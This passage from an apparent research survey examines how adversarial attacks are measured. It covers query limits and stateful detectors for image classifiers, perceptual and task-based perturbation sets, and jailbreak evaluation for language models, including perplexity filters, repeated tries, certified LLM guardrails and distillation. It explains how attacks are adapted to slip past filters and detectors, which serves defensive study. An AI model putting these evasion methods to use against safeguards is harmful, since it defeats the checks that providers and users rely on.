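| ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| trained against transfer | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

After this training, the untargeted attacks caused the network to make hardly more errors than it made without them. However, its error rate on unaltered images had nearly doubled, and the attacks dated from 2019. In 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, images prepared using public image encoders still misled several companies' commercial models.

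Attackers can also combine the two approaches by starting from a transferred picture and refining it with a few queries, or they can train the surrogate on the target's answers. Eykholt and colleagues concede that an attacker could do this training by querying the target with ordinary, dissimilar pictures, which a detector of near-duplicates would not flag, and they offer no remedy.

Some perturbations fool a model on many pictures, so the attacker has to search only once. If finding one takes 100,000 queries and it then works on 10,000 pictures, the attacker has used an average of ten queries per picture. A limit on the queries for each picture would miss this, although a detector might still flag the original search. A detector of near-duplicates also doesn't help against the test-set attack, because that attack uses unrelated, unaltered pictures.

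Finally, a provider cannot enforce a query limit on a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The device's owner cannot read the parameters but can query the model as often as they like.

### Counting only the queries that get flagged

Most attack papers treat all queries as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for forbidden material. Someone who wants to post a banned picture can upload holiday photographs all day without consequences, but each upload that the filter flags as banned may bring a warning or a suspension. They therefore propose measuring an attack by

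cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. If c_flagged is large enough, only flagged queries matter.

The counts for both kinds of query come from existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, where the image's original label was treated as the forbidden class. Each count is the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 in l2 norm or 8/255 in l-infinity norm.

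| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| l2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| l2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| l2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| l-infinity | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| l-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. Counting only flagged queries does not change the ranking of the attacks, since those with fewer queries in total also had fewer flagged ones. The ranking changed when Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to replace flagged queries with harmless ones. OPT, the slowest of the l2 attacks, then needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than the 953 needed by the standard HopSkipJumpAttack.

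To achieve this improvement, the redesigned OPT made about 350 times as many harmless queries as before, or roughly 1.7 million. It made 267 fewer flagged queries than the standard HopSkipJumpAttack, so it is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, and they conclude that l2 attacks may not be worth the cost against such platforms. The redesigned RayS was a clearer improvement because it made less than half as many flagged queries and only about 3.4 times as many harmless ones.

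They also tried RayS on a commercial nudity filter, using 200 pictures. The filter was harder to fool than the research models, and the perturbations, at 32/255, were noticeable. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the redesigned attack needed 311, with 79 flagged. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, as Facebook did, attacking with one picture would use up about 25 accounts with the original attack and about 12 with the redesigned one. Losing that many accounts is a far stronger deterrent than a few cents in query fees.

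Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that harmless queries also use up an attacker's resources. X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day per account. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million harmless ones would lose about ten accounts to violations but need about 400 more to stay within the daily limit. They designed attacks that minimise a weighted total of flagged and harmless queries, for any ratio between the two weights, and these were up to 40% better than earlier attacks in some settings. The best attack therefore depends on the platform's rules as well as the classifier.

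Debenedetti and colleagues left stateful detection out of their comparison. An attack that avoids flagged queries by sending more than a million harmless variations of one picture should be much easier for Blacklight to detect. If a platform both punished violations and looked for near-duplicates, an attacker would have to trade the risk of being caught for one against the risk of being caught for the other.

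### Where a limit holds

A limit on queries is easiest to enforce where outsiders get no answers. More than a third of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed allowed outsiders no queries at all. A hospital's software for detecting improper access to records, or a company's network monitor, doesn't need to show its results to the people being monitored. An attacker then has to infer the result from later events, such as malware that stops sending signals, and each attempt may start an investigation.

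Systems in which a failed attempt has consequences can also enforce a limit on queries. Eykholt and colleagues compare query monitoring to a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, and a face-recognition lock can do the same. Social networks can close accounts for repeated violations. This doesn't fix an exact number of queries, because people can buy more accounts, but it can make each flagged query expensive.

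The limit is much weaker for a paid service that labels any picture for any customer. Such a service has to return an answer, usually has no forbidden class of image that would justify penalizing the sender, and may have honest customers who send thousands of similar images. Stateful detection can slow attackers down and raise their costs, but the adaptive attacks of 2023 show that it does not reliably cap the number of queries. If the model is on the user's device, has leaked or is free to download, queries cannot be limited, and the white-box test correctly reflects the attacker's access.

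Even an enforceable limit restricts only attacks that need queries. If similar models are publicly available, an attacker may craft adversarial images on one of them and succeed at the first attempt, without having queried the target before. The owner of a system with an enforceable limit can reasonably set aside white-box robust accuracy, but still has to measure the model's accuracy against these transferred images and against attacks that use the few dozen queries the limit allows.

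## Whether models still fail when the permitted changes are redefined

If models score badly only because the norm ball is the wrong set of permitted changes, their scores should recover under a better one.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, describe a permitted set by a function A that takes the starting picture x and a list of settings δ:

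permitted pictures = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

For the norm ball, A(x, δ) is x + δ. In other sets, δ may describe how pixels move or how bright each flake of artificial snow is, and the norm limits these settings instead of the changes to pixel values. The attacker still looks for the most damaging permitted picture, so robust accuracy means the same thing.

### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction (three pixels for CIFAR-10). Each change is defined by only an angle and two shifts, so a search can cover the possible combinations fairly densely. They tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image.

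| Network | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained for l-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Training against l-infinity perturbations hardly helped on CIFAR-10, and it made the digit classifier perform far worse than an ordinary one. Even a single random change lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points, so some of these errors could occur without an attacker, for example when someone holds a camera badly.

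Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred because rotating a picture cuts off its corners. They put the pictures on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6%.

Gradient-based search worked poorly in this set. Two hundred steps of PGD on the three settings lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.7%, because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck. Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

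Training removed much of the weakness. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. At test time, they took a vote among the network's predictions on several randomly moved copies of each input. Worst-case accuracy rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, so they are probably much easier to cover in training than a norm ball with 3,072 dimensions.

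### One function for every pixel

A norm-bounded attacker chooses a separate change for each pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, require the attacker to choose a single function f and apply it everywhere:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Two pixels of the same colour must therefore still match after the change, which preserves outlines and shading. A uniform change can be larger than separate changes to each pixel before people notice it. For example, lightening a picture by 10% raises a pixel value of 0.80 to 0.88, or about 20 steps out of 255, while the usual l-infinity bound allows only eight.

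Their attack, ReColorAdv, changes colours in this way under two limits. No colour may change too much, and similar colours must change in similar ways, so if green becomes lighter, yellow-green does too. They measured colour differences on a scale designed to match human vision.

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi compared this attack with an l-infinity attack at 8/255 and a warping attack, in which each pixel takes its value from a nearby point. The table gives accuracy under each attack and all three at once. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was also designed for norm-bounded changes.

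| Network | No attack | l-infinity | Colour | Warping | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| trained for l-infinity | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| trained for colour | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| trained for warping | 82.7% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

Robustness to norm-bounded changes carries over to other kinds of change here. The network trained against l-infinity changes withstood colour changes better than the network trained on colour changes, and TRADES did best against each attack used alone. Both did worse against warping, and almost nothing withstood the combined attacks.

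Recolouring can fool even a classifier that ignores colour, because a change of colour can also change brightness. When Laidlaw and Feizi converted every picture to greyscale first, the colour attack still lowered the accuracy of an otherwise undefended network to 4.1%.

### Distances meant to match perception

An image altered in several ways at once may no longer look like the original. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, checked this with two measures of how different two pictures appear. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network and compares their activations, the values computed in the network's inner layers.

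A CIFAR-10 network trained on combinations of warping and changes to pixel values was 36.1% accurate when attacked with pixel-value changes of up to 8/255 alone. When the attacker could also move pixels by up to 0.4 of a pixel's width, accuracy fell to 22.8%, even though the altered images were closer to the originals by SSIM and LPIPS, two measures of perceptual similarity.

Jordan and colleagues trained a network only on pixel changes. It correctly classified 81.3% of unaltered pictures, 38.1% under the pixel attack it was trained for, 14.0% under warping and 5.4% under the two combined. Its accuracy under small rotations and shifts was 58.9%, but this figure is probably too high because it comes from a gradient search, which Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable for such changes.

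Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, made the perceptual distance itself the bound. Let φ(x) be the list of a network's activations for the picture x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The LPIPS distance is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

and the attacker may submit any picture x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, however it came about. Projecting back into this set is hard because its shape is so irregular. Their stronger attack instead subtracts a penalty from the loss when the picture is too far away and adjusts the weight of the penalty until the result is within the bound. On ImageNet-100, a selection of a hundred ImageNet classes, this attack lowered the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

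Training on such pictures also helped against other attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks against five attacks (l-infinity, l2, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG-compressed data) and counted a picture as correct only if the network withstood all five. A network trained against l-infinity attacks scored 0.5%, and one trained against l2 attacks scored 12.3%. The perceptually trained network scored 32.5%, although it had not trained on any of the five.

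To test whether LPIPS matches human judgement, they asked online workers how noticeable seven kinds of adversarial change were at several strengths. The answers correlated well with LPIPS distance. This supports using LPIPS to measure those seven kinds of change, but it is weaker evidence about an attack that searches for mistakes in LPIPS itself.

Such mistakes are likely, because a neural network computes the distance. If the network does not respond to some feature of a picture, changing that feature adds nothing to the distance, even if people see a different object. The classifiers with excessive invariance in the digit experiments had this flaw. The opposite error is also possible. An ordinary adversarial perturbation can greatly change a network's activations while being invisible to a person, so the LPIPS bound might exclude a harmless change. Some of the attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues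 measured the distance with activations from the classifier under attack. Tramèr and colleagues' proof applies here too, so a distance that never made such mistakes would already solve the classification problem.

### Attacks that the model has not trained on

A defender who trains on one set of changes may face another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of the paper on unforeseen adversaries, built a benchmark of six attacks for testing only: l1 changes, warping, altered JPEG data, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. They scored each model against each attack by

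100 × (model's accuracy) / (best accuracy from training on that attack),

with both accuracies summed over six strengths. A score near 100 therefore means that a model does about as well as one that knew the attack in advance.

Testing a network only against the type of attack it was trained on can hide a loss of robustness to other attacks. On ImageNet-100, an undefended network averaged 14.0 against the six unseen attacks. Training against l-infinity changes of up to 4 steps out of 255 raised that average to 42.3. Raising the limit to 32 steps increased the score against l-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average against the unseen attacks to 31.8.

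Training for l2 worked better and reached 50.7. Kang and colleagues then trained on l2 and l-infinity together, which took twice the computation and gained only 0.2 points. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than adversarial examples, also helped, raising a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2.

The later version by Kaufmann and colleagues has eight core attacks and reports plain average accuracy. Its attacks include wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons laid over the picture (the kaleidoscope attack), and blocks that make the picture look low-resolution. The table shows some of their ImageNet results, and its l-infinity column uses a bound of 4/255.

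| Model | Unaltered | l-infinity | Average of 8 unseen attacks | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained for l-infinity | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained for l2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, trained for l-infinity | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
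| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

Norm training gave the ResNet-50 a small but clear improvement against unseen attacks. Across different designs, however, the norm score poorly predicts performance on unseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassified everything under the l-infinity attack but did almost twice as well on the unseen attacks as the ResNet-50 trained for l-infinity. It is a newer and larger network with more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of norm training, but it does show that a model can fail completely inside the norm ball and still classify some images correctly under other attacks.

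ViT-base and DINOv2 have similar averages over eight attacks but very different weaknesses. ViT-base, trained against l-infinity perturbations, withstood the JPEG attack on more than half of the images but failed on most under the kaleidoscope attack. DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of images without adversarial training, did the reverse. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best.

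These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the norm ball creates the weakness. If it did, an ordinary ResNet-50 should do well once the norm ball is removed, but its accuracy against the unseen attacks was 1.6%. Carlini and colleagues predicted that a model that fails inside the norm ball will almost certainly fail elsewhere. The prediction holds for ConvNeXt-V2-large because an accuracy of 19.2% is still a failure by any practical standard, not because its two scores are similar.

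The exact percentages mean less, because researchers choose how strong each attack is and weaker attacks would have given higher scores. Kang and colleagues raised an attack's strength until the accuracy of even a network trained against adversarial examples fell below 25% or the pictures began to confuse people. Kaufmann and colleagues picked their eight attacks partly because they were effective, and reported results at the middle of three strengths after checking with people that the pictures kept their meaning. It is also unclear who would attack a classifier with wood grain or kaleidoscope patterns, so these unforeseen attacks may not be realistic.

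Better training can raise these scores. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined l-infinity training with PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns. Average accuracy against unseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 84.3% to 87.1%.

### A total budget with a cap on each pixel

Some researchers combine norms instead of leaving them behind. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, give the attacker an l1 budget for the whole picture and a separate cap for each pixel:

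(|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) / n ≤ 4/255, and |δᵢ| ≤ Eᵢ for every i.

The caps Eᵢ vary at random around 12/255. An attacker who changes values by 12 steps each can change only a third of them. The caps also stop the attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation in a few pixels, which a plain l1 bound would allow.

When the amount of change is limited, the attacker has to choose where in the picture to make it. Shirian and Vadaei compute how strongly the correct label's score depends on each location in the unaltered picture. They then reward the attack for placing changes where that dependence is above average and penalise it for placing them elsewhere. Their attack put 19% to 30% of the total change into the most sensitive tenth of the picture, compared with about 11% for standard attacks under the same limits.

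Across ten robust models, the new attack succeeded on 18% to 55% of the pictures the models had classified correctly. The lowest rate was for Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 network, whose overall accuracy fell from 93.7% to about 77%. The best standard attack would have left it at about 84%. Even a randomly shuffled sensitivity map raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 10.2% to 14.2%, so the standard attacks fell well short of the worst case. The new attack may also fall short, because an adapted version of a specialised l1 attack did better in separate comparisons.

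The proposal does little to answer the critics of norms. Shirian and Vadaei do not claim to have invented the caps and are mainly interested in how to use the budget. Like the usual bounds, the caps still forbid moving a white stroke sideways by one pixel. Their attack also produced more visible changes, by LPIPS and other measures, than standard attacks under the same limits.

### Constraints set by the task

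Outside images, an altered input often doesn't need to resemble the original. With malware, the attacker may use any file that still does its harm, and no norm describes that set. Detectors failed under limits of this kind in the malware and phishing competitions of 2020 and 2021.

For a table of records, a sensible limit is what each change costs the attacker:

c₁·|δ₁| + c₂·|δ₂| + … + cₙ·|δₙ| ≤ B,

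where cᵢ is the price of changing entry i by one unit and B is the attacker's budget. Suppose a fraud detector looks at how many accounts a customer has and how old the oldest one is. If an extra account costs $20 and nobody can backdate an old one, a fraudster with $100 can add five accounts but cannot change the age. This is an l1 norm with weights, but its bound has a meaning that 8/255 lacks, since a fraudster will not spend more than the fraud is worth. The model may still fail within that budget, so the test remains a worst-case search.

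Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that their single-function rule could also apply to fraud, where someone might alter all their financial activity in the same way, but they tested it only on images.

### Why an attacker who need not stay close needs fewer queries

The limits on perturbations and on queries also affect each other. If the set of permitted perturbations grows, an attacker usually needs fewer queries to do the same amount of damage, and never needs more, because they can ignore the new options.

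Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) measured the saving in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker wants an ImageNet classifier to give a chosen label and does not care what the picture looks like. The attack starts from a uniformly grey picture and targets each of the thousand labels in turn. They also ran two older methods, ZOO (which estimates the gradient pixel by pixel) and the method of Ilyas and colleagues, from the same picture, with and without a limit on distance.

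| Attack | Limit on distance | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | yes | 111,218 |
| ZOO | no | 77,513 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | yes | 3,948 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | no | 3,770 |
| repeated tile | no | 1,959 |
| repeated tile, with momentum | no | 1,701 |

Removing the limit cut ZOO's queries by 30% but the more efficient method's by less than 5%. Du and colleagues achieved a larger reduction by searching for a pattern in a square of 64 by 64 pixels and repeating it across the whole picture, which left about 22 times fewer pixels to choose. This approach suits an attacker who does not care how the picture looks, and it cut the number of queries to 1,959. Adding momentum, which averages each step with earlier ones, reduced it to 1,701, which is 57% fewer than the method of Ilyas and colleagues needed with the limit.

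Being able to choose the starting picture may matter even more. Ilyas and colleagues had needed a median of 11,550 queries when they started from photographs, under a similar limit on distance. A grey picture contains no object whose label the attacker must first overcome. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average. The experiment also does not show that tiling requires a visible change, since an attacker could repeat a faint pattern within a norm ball.

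The method also worked on a commercial service. Clarifai's food classifier labelled the grey picture "vegetable" with 87.7% confidence. After about 5,000 queries, which cost about $6 at the listed price, it labelled the altered picture "apple" with 90% confidence.

Rotations save many more queries. With ten random tries per picture, Engstrom and colleagues fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 78% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Within the norm ball, RIBA needed a median of 50 queries, though on a different network. The ten tries also don't depend on the network's earlier answers, so a detector that looks for such dependence, like that of Lee and colleagues, should find nothing.

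Query counts from attacks confined to a norm ball can therefore make a query limit look safer than it is. This complicates Głuch and Urbanke's proposal, which limits queries but expects models to withstand almost any kind of perturbation.

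## The same dispute over language models

Głuch and Urbanke wanted models to withstand almost any input from an attacker with a limited number of queries. Chatbots come close to this setting. Users may type anything, and with most leading models they see only the answers the provider's service returns, not the parameters. Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

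Researchers have no accepted norm for text. The number of changed words, the obvious counterpart of l0, is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "The tenant may not keep pets" differs by one word from "The tenant may keep pets" and means the opposite, while "Animals are welcome in the flat" replaces nearly every word and means much the same. A jailbreak also has no original that it must resemble. It is what Gilmer and colleagues call a content-constrained input, which must carry a certain request but may otherwise look like anything.

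Without a norm ball, researchers also lose their automatic labels, so they need a judge to decide whether an answer fulfils the harmful request. The judge is commonly another language model. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a judge able to recognise every jailbreak would already solve the problem, as a perfect measure of distance would for images.

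### A bound on how improbable a prompt may be

Boreiko and colleagues propose a limit on how unlikely a prompt may be as a piece of text. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The counts give the probability that token b follows token a:

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs).

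They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection does not get a probability of zero. A run of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

A prompt is within the bound if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. With this threshold, 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

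If each of the seven pairs has a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Replacing one with a one-in-a-billion pair raises the perplexity to about 7,200, which is still within the bound. Replacing two raises it to about 52,000, which exceeds the bound. The bound allows an odd name or a typing error but rules out long stretches of gibberish.

A provider can enforce this bound by looking up each pair in a table and rejecting prompts that exceed the limit. An image service cannot enforce 8/255 this way because it never receives the picture the attacker started from. Unlike ε, however, this bound does not guarantee that the right response stays the same, since a harmful request can be fluent.

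Boreiko and colleagues adapted five published attacks to the bound and tested them on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

| Attack | Average success without the bound | Average success when adapted to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDan | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter effectively blocked prompts from the original versions of PRS and GCG, so testing only those versions would have made it look strong. After adaptation, PRS lost only seven points on average, although on one model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 82% to 63%. The adapted PRS and GCG also still outperformed the three attacks designed from the start to produce fluent text. Little of these models' measured weakness therefore came from allowing the attacker to write gibberish. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier,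 so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

The threat model also includes how much computation an attack takes. Boreiko and colleagues chose not to measure perplexity with the target model, because an attacker would then have to run that model on every candidate prompt. They worried that the extra computation would be mistaken for robustness, the same error Athalye and colleagues had found in image defences.

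Another kind of constraint limits where the attacker may write. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. The attacker may add any text to one field, for example the complaint, but cannot change the question, the list of answers or the other fields. This rule reflects who writes each part of the input in a working system, so it meets Gilmer and colleagues' demand for a real case in which attackers must obey the rules. It does not limit how much text the attacker may add, and the main remaining cost is the price of each query.

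### Why 100 tries at 1% rarely give 63%

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of N = 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. The same attack could therefore have a success rate of 1% in one paper and 63% in another.

Papers also differ in how they count successes. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, distinguish the average success rate over all tries from the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten requests ten times, and five of the requests succeed twice each while the other five never do. The average success rate is 10%, but 50% of the requests succeed at least once.

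Their experiments show how far real tries depart from the formula. As a baseline, they sent six models 100 undisguised harmful requests and repeated each one. The right-hand column below is calculated from their result for five tries, as if every try on every model had the same independent chance of succeeding, about 5%.

| Tries per request | Requests that succeeded at least once | Expected from independent tries |
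|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.67% | 22.67% |
| 15 | 30.00% | 54% |
| 36 | 34.33% | 84% |
| 80 | 36.83% | 98% |

Some of the gap arises because the six models differ. After 80 tries, 98 of the 100 requests had succeeded on Vicuna, an older open model, but only 11 had on GPT-4o. The formula also fails for GPT-4o alone. Successes rose from 7 after five tries to 11 after 80, but would have reached 69 if the tries were independent.

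Requests also differ in how often they succeed. If ten requests in a hundred succeed on one try in ten and the other ninety never do, the average chance per try is 1%, but even 100 tries at each request will get answers to only about ten of them. For a given average, such differences always make the share of requests answered lower than the formula's value.

Other factors can raise or lower the measured success rate of repeated tries. Repeating a prompt gains nothing if the model always gives the same answer to it, and a provider can cut the tries short by closing the account. Attackers who learn from each answer can do better than independent tries. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. A judge that wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as a success would, if its errors were independent, report a success on about 8% of requests after 80 refusals each.

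Therefore, no general formula can convert a success rate at one budget into a rate at another, and researchers comparing two attacks have to measure both at the same budget. Luo and Han cap the number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each variant.

An attack's measured benefit can depend heavily on whether it is compared with the same number of plain requests. An attack called I-GCG succeeded on 31% of requests with 15 queries, one point more than the 30% reached by sending the plain request 15 times. Comparing it with five plain requests, which reach 22.67%, would make the gain look like about eight points. On the stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, three other attacks did worse than plain repetition. Within five queries they succeeded on at most 1% of requests, while repetition succeeded on 7% and 5%, respectively.

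Birur and colleagues describe the same difficulty with decision models. An earlier attack, JevOut, had a reported success rate of 61% to 73% with at most 64 accepted queries per decision, and its additions had to read naturally. Their own attack allowed 256 queries for each wrong answer it targeted and didn't require natural-sounding additions. Its success rate ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the model. They warn that, because of these differences, a gap between papers can't be attributed to the search method alone.

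### Putting a price on each query

Equal budgets still give the same credit to a success on the first query and one on the last. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for later successes, because every extra call to the model gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A successful attack scores

1 − 0.2 · (K / N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the largest number allowed. A failed attack scores zero. Success on the first call earns 1, success halfway through the budget earns 0.95, and success at the very end earns 0.8.

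On the Zephyr model, the PAP attack, which makes one call, had an ordinary success rate of 60.82%, and the PAIR attack, which makes up to 20, had 60%. The discount left PAP's rate unchanged and lowered PAIR's to 48%.

The score does not put attacks on a common scale, however, because N is each attack's own limit. PAIR loses a fifth of its score for using all 20 of its calls, while GCG, with a limit of 250, would lose only a twentieth for using 125. PAIR's scores fell by exactly a fifth on all three models tested, so for this attack the discounted score adds no information to the ordinary rate. GCG also needs the model's gradients, so an attacker would run it on their own copy, where no provider is watching. The weight of 0.2 is also a free choice, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues at least tried to derive the weight of a flagged image from the rules of real platforms.

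*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which Menon and Cheng name as the closest work to theirs, measures the attacker's effort in computation and plots risk against it. This curve avoids choosing a single budget, as Scionis and colleagues' curves avoid choosing a single ε. But Menon and Cheng want to measure the attacker's exposure to detection, and computation on the attacker's own machine does not add to that exposure.

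Testers can also measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak for every system it examined. A test with no limit on effort would therefore give all of them the same score. Yet for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It also depended on the type of request, with help on biological misuse taking 5 hours to get and other harmful content taking 10 minutes.

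### A guarantee for a single try

Many providers use a guardrail, a filter that blocks or allows each input to a language model or each answer from it. The filter may itself be a general-purpose language model that follows standing instructions, called a system prompt. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose the system prompt so that, with high confidence, the filter misses no more than a stated share of attacks.

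The guarantee comes from counting errors on attacks set aside for the purpose. If a filter misses none of 100 attacks drawn at random, its true miss rate is, with 90% confidence, at most

1 − 0.1^(1/100) ≈ 2.3%.

A developer who picks the best of 20 sets of instructions has had 20 chances to get a good result by luck, so each set must pass a stricter test. Dividing the permitted 10% chance of error by 20 leaves 0.5% for each set, which gives 1 − 0.005^(1/100), or about 5.2%.

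In the terms used for images, this guarantee limits the risk, not the adversarial risk. It covers one try with an attack drawn from the same mix as the test set. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and tries are independent, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. Jawad and colleagues say that their guarantee does not extend to repeated queries or to attackers who adapt, and that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate it.

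They tested repetition separately, with up to 100 tries per attack. The attacks were instructions hidden in otherwise harmless documents. A filter whose instructions came from GEPA, a standard method for optimising prompts, missed 33% of attacks on one try and 80% within 100 tries. A filter certified for a miss rate of 10% missed 2% on one try and no more than 7% within 100. If the tries had been independent, each with a 2% chance of success, the certified filter would have missed 87% of attacks within 100 tries, so it mostly kept stopping the attacks it had stopped once.

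That filter achieved this partly by blocking many inputs. It let through only 58% of harmless ones, compared with 90% for the GEPA filter. A version certified for 20% let through 86% of harmless inputs and missed 11% of attacks on a single try.

### Copying a model through its answers

Attackers need far more queries to copy a language model than to jailbreak it. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill one without permission by querying it through a public service. The competitor wants the copy itself, not a way to prepare adversarial examples.

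Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examine a defence called antidistillation sampling. It alters the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from the answers, but this also makes the teacher less accurate. In the original evaluation, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

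That evaluation let the attacker ask each question only once, so it treated two quantities as one. Libon and colleagues separate them into the data budget D, which is the number of different prompts the attacker has, and the query budget Q, which is the number of calls to the teacher. The difference matters because writing good prompts takes a lot of work, while reusing an old one requires only another call.

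They kept D at 5,231 school mathematics problems and raised Q in steps from 5,231 to 20,924. The student's accuracy rose steadily with Q. At the defence's three weakest settings, two queries per problem restored almost all of the lost accuracy. With the same defence and models, the measured damage to the student was about 40% or only a few percent, depending on the assumed query budget.

Part of the apparent protection disappeared without additional queries, because the original evaluation had assumed the attacker would train on the answers exactly as they arrived. A third part of the threat model, which Libon and colleagues call the interface profile, describes what the service lets users send and see. Changing one feature of this profile raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points.

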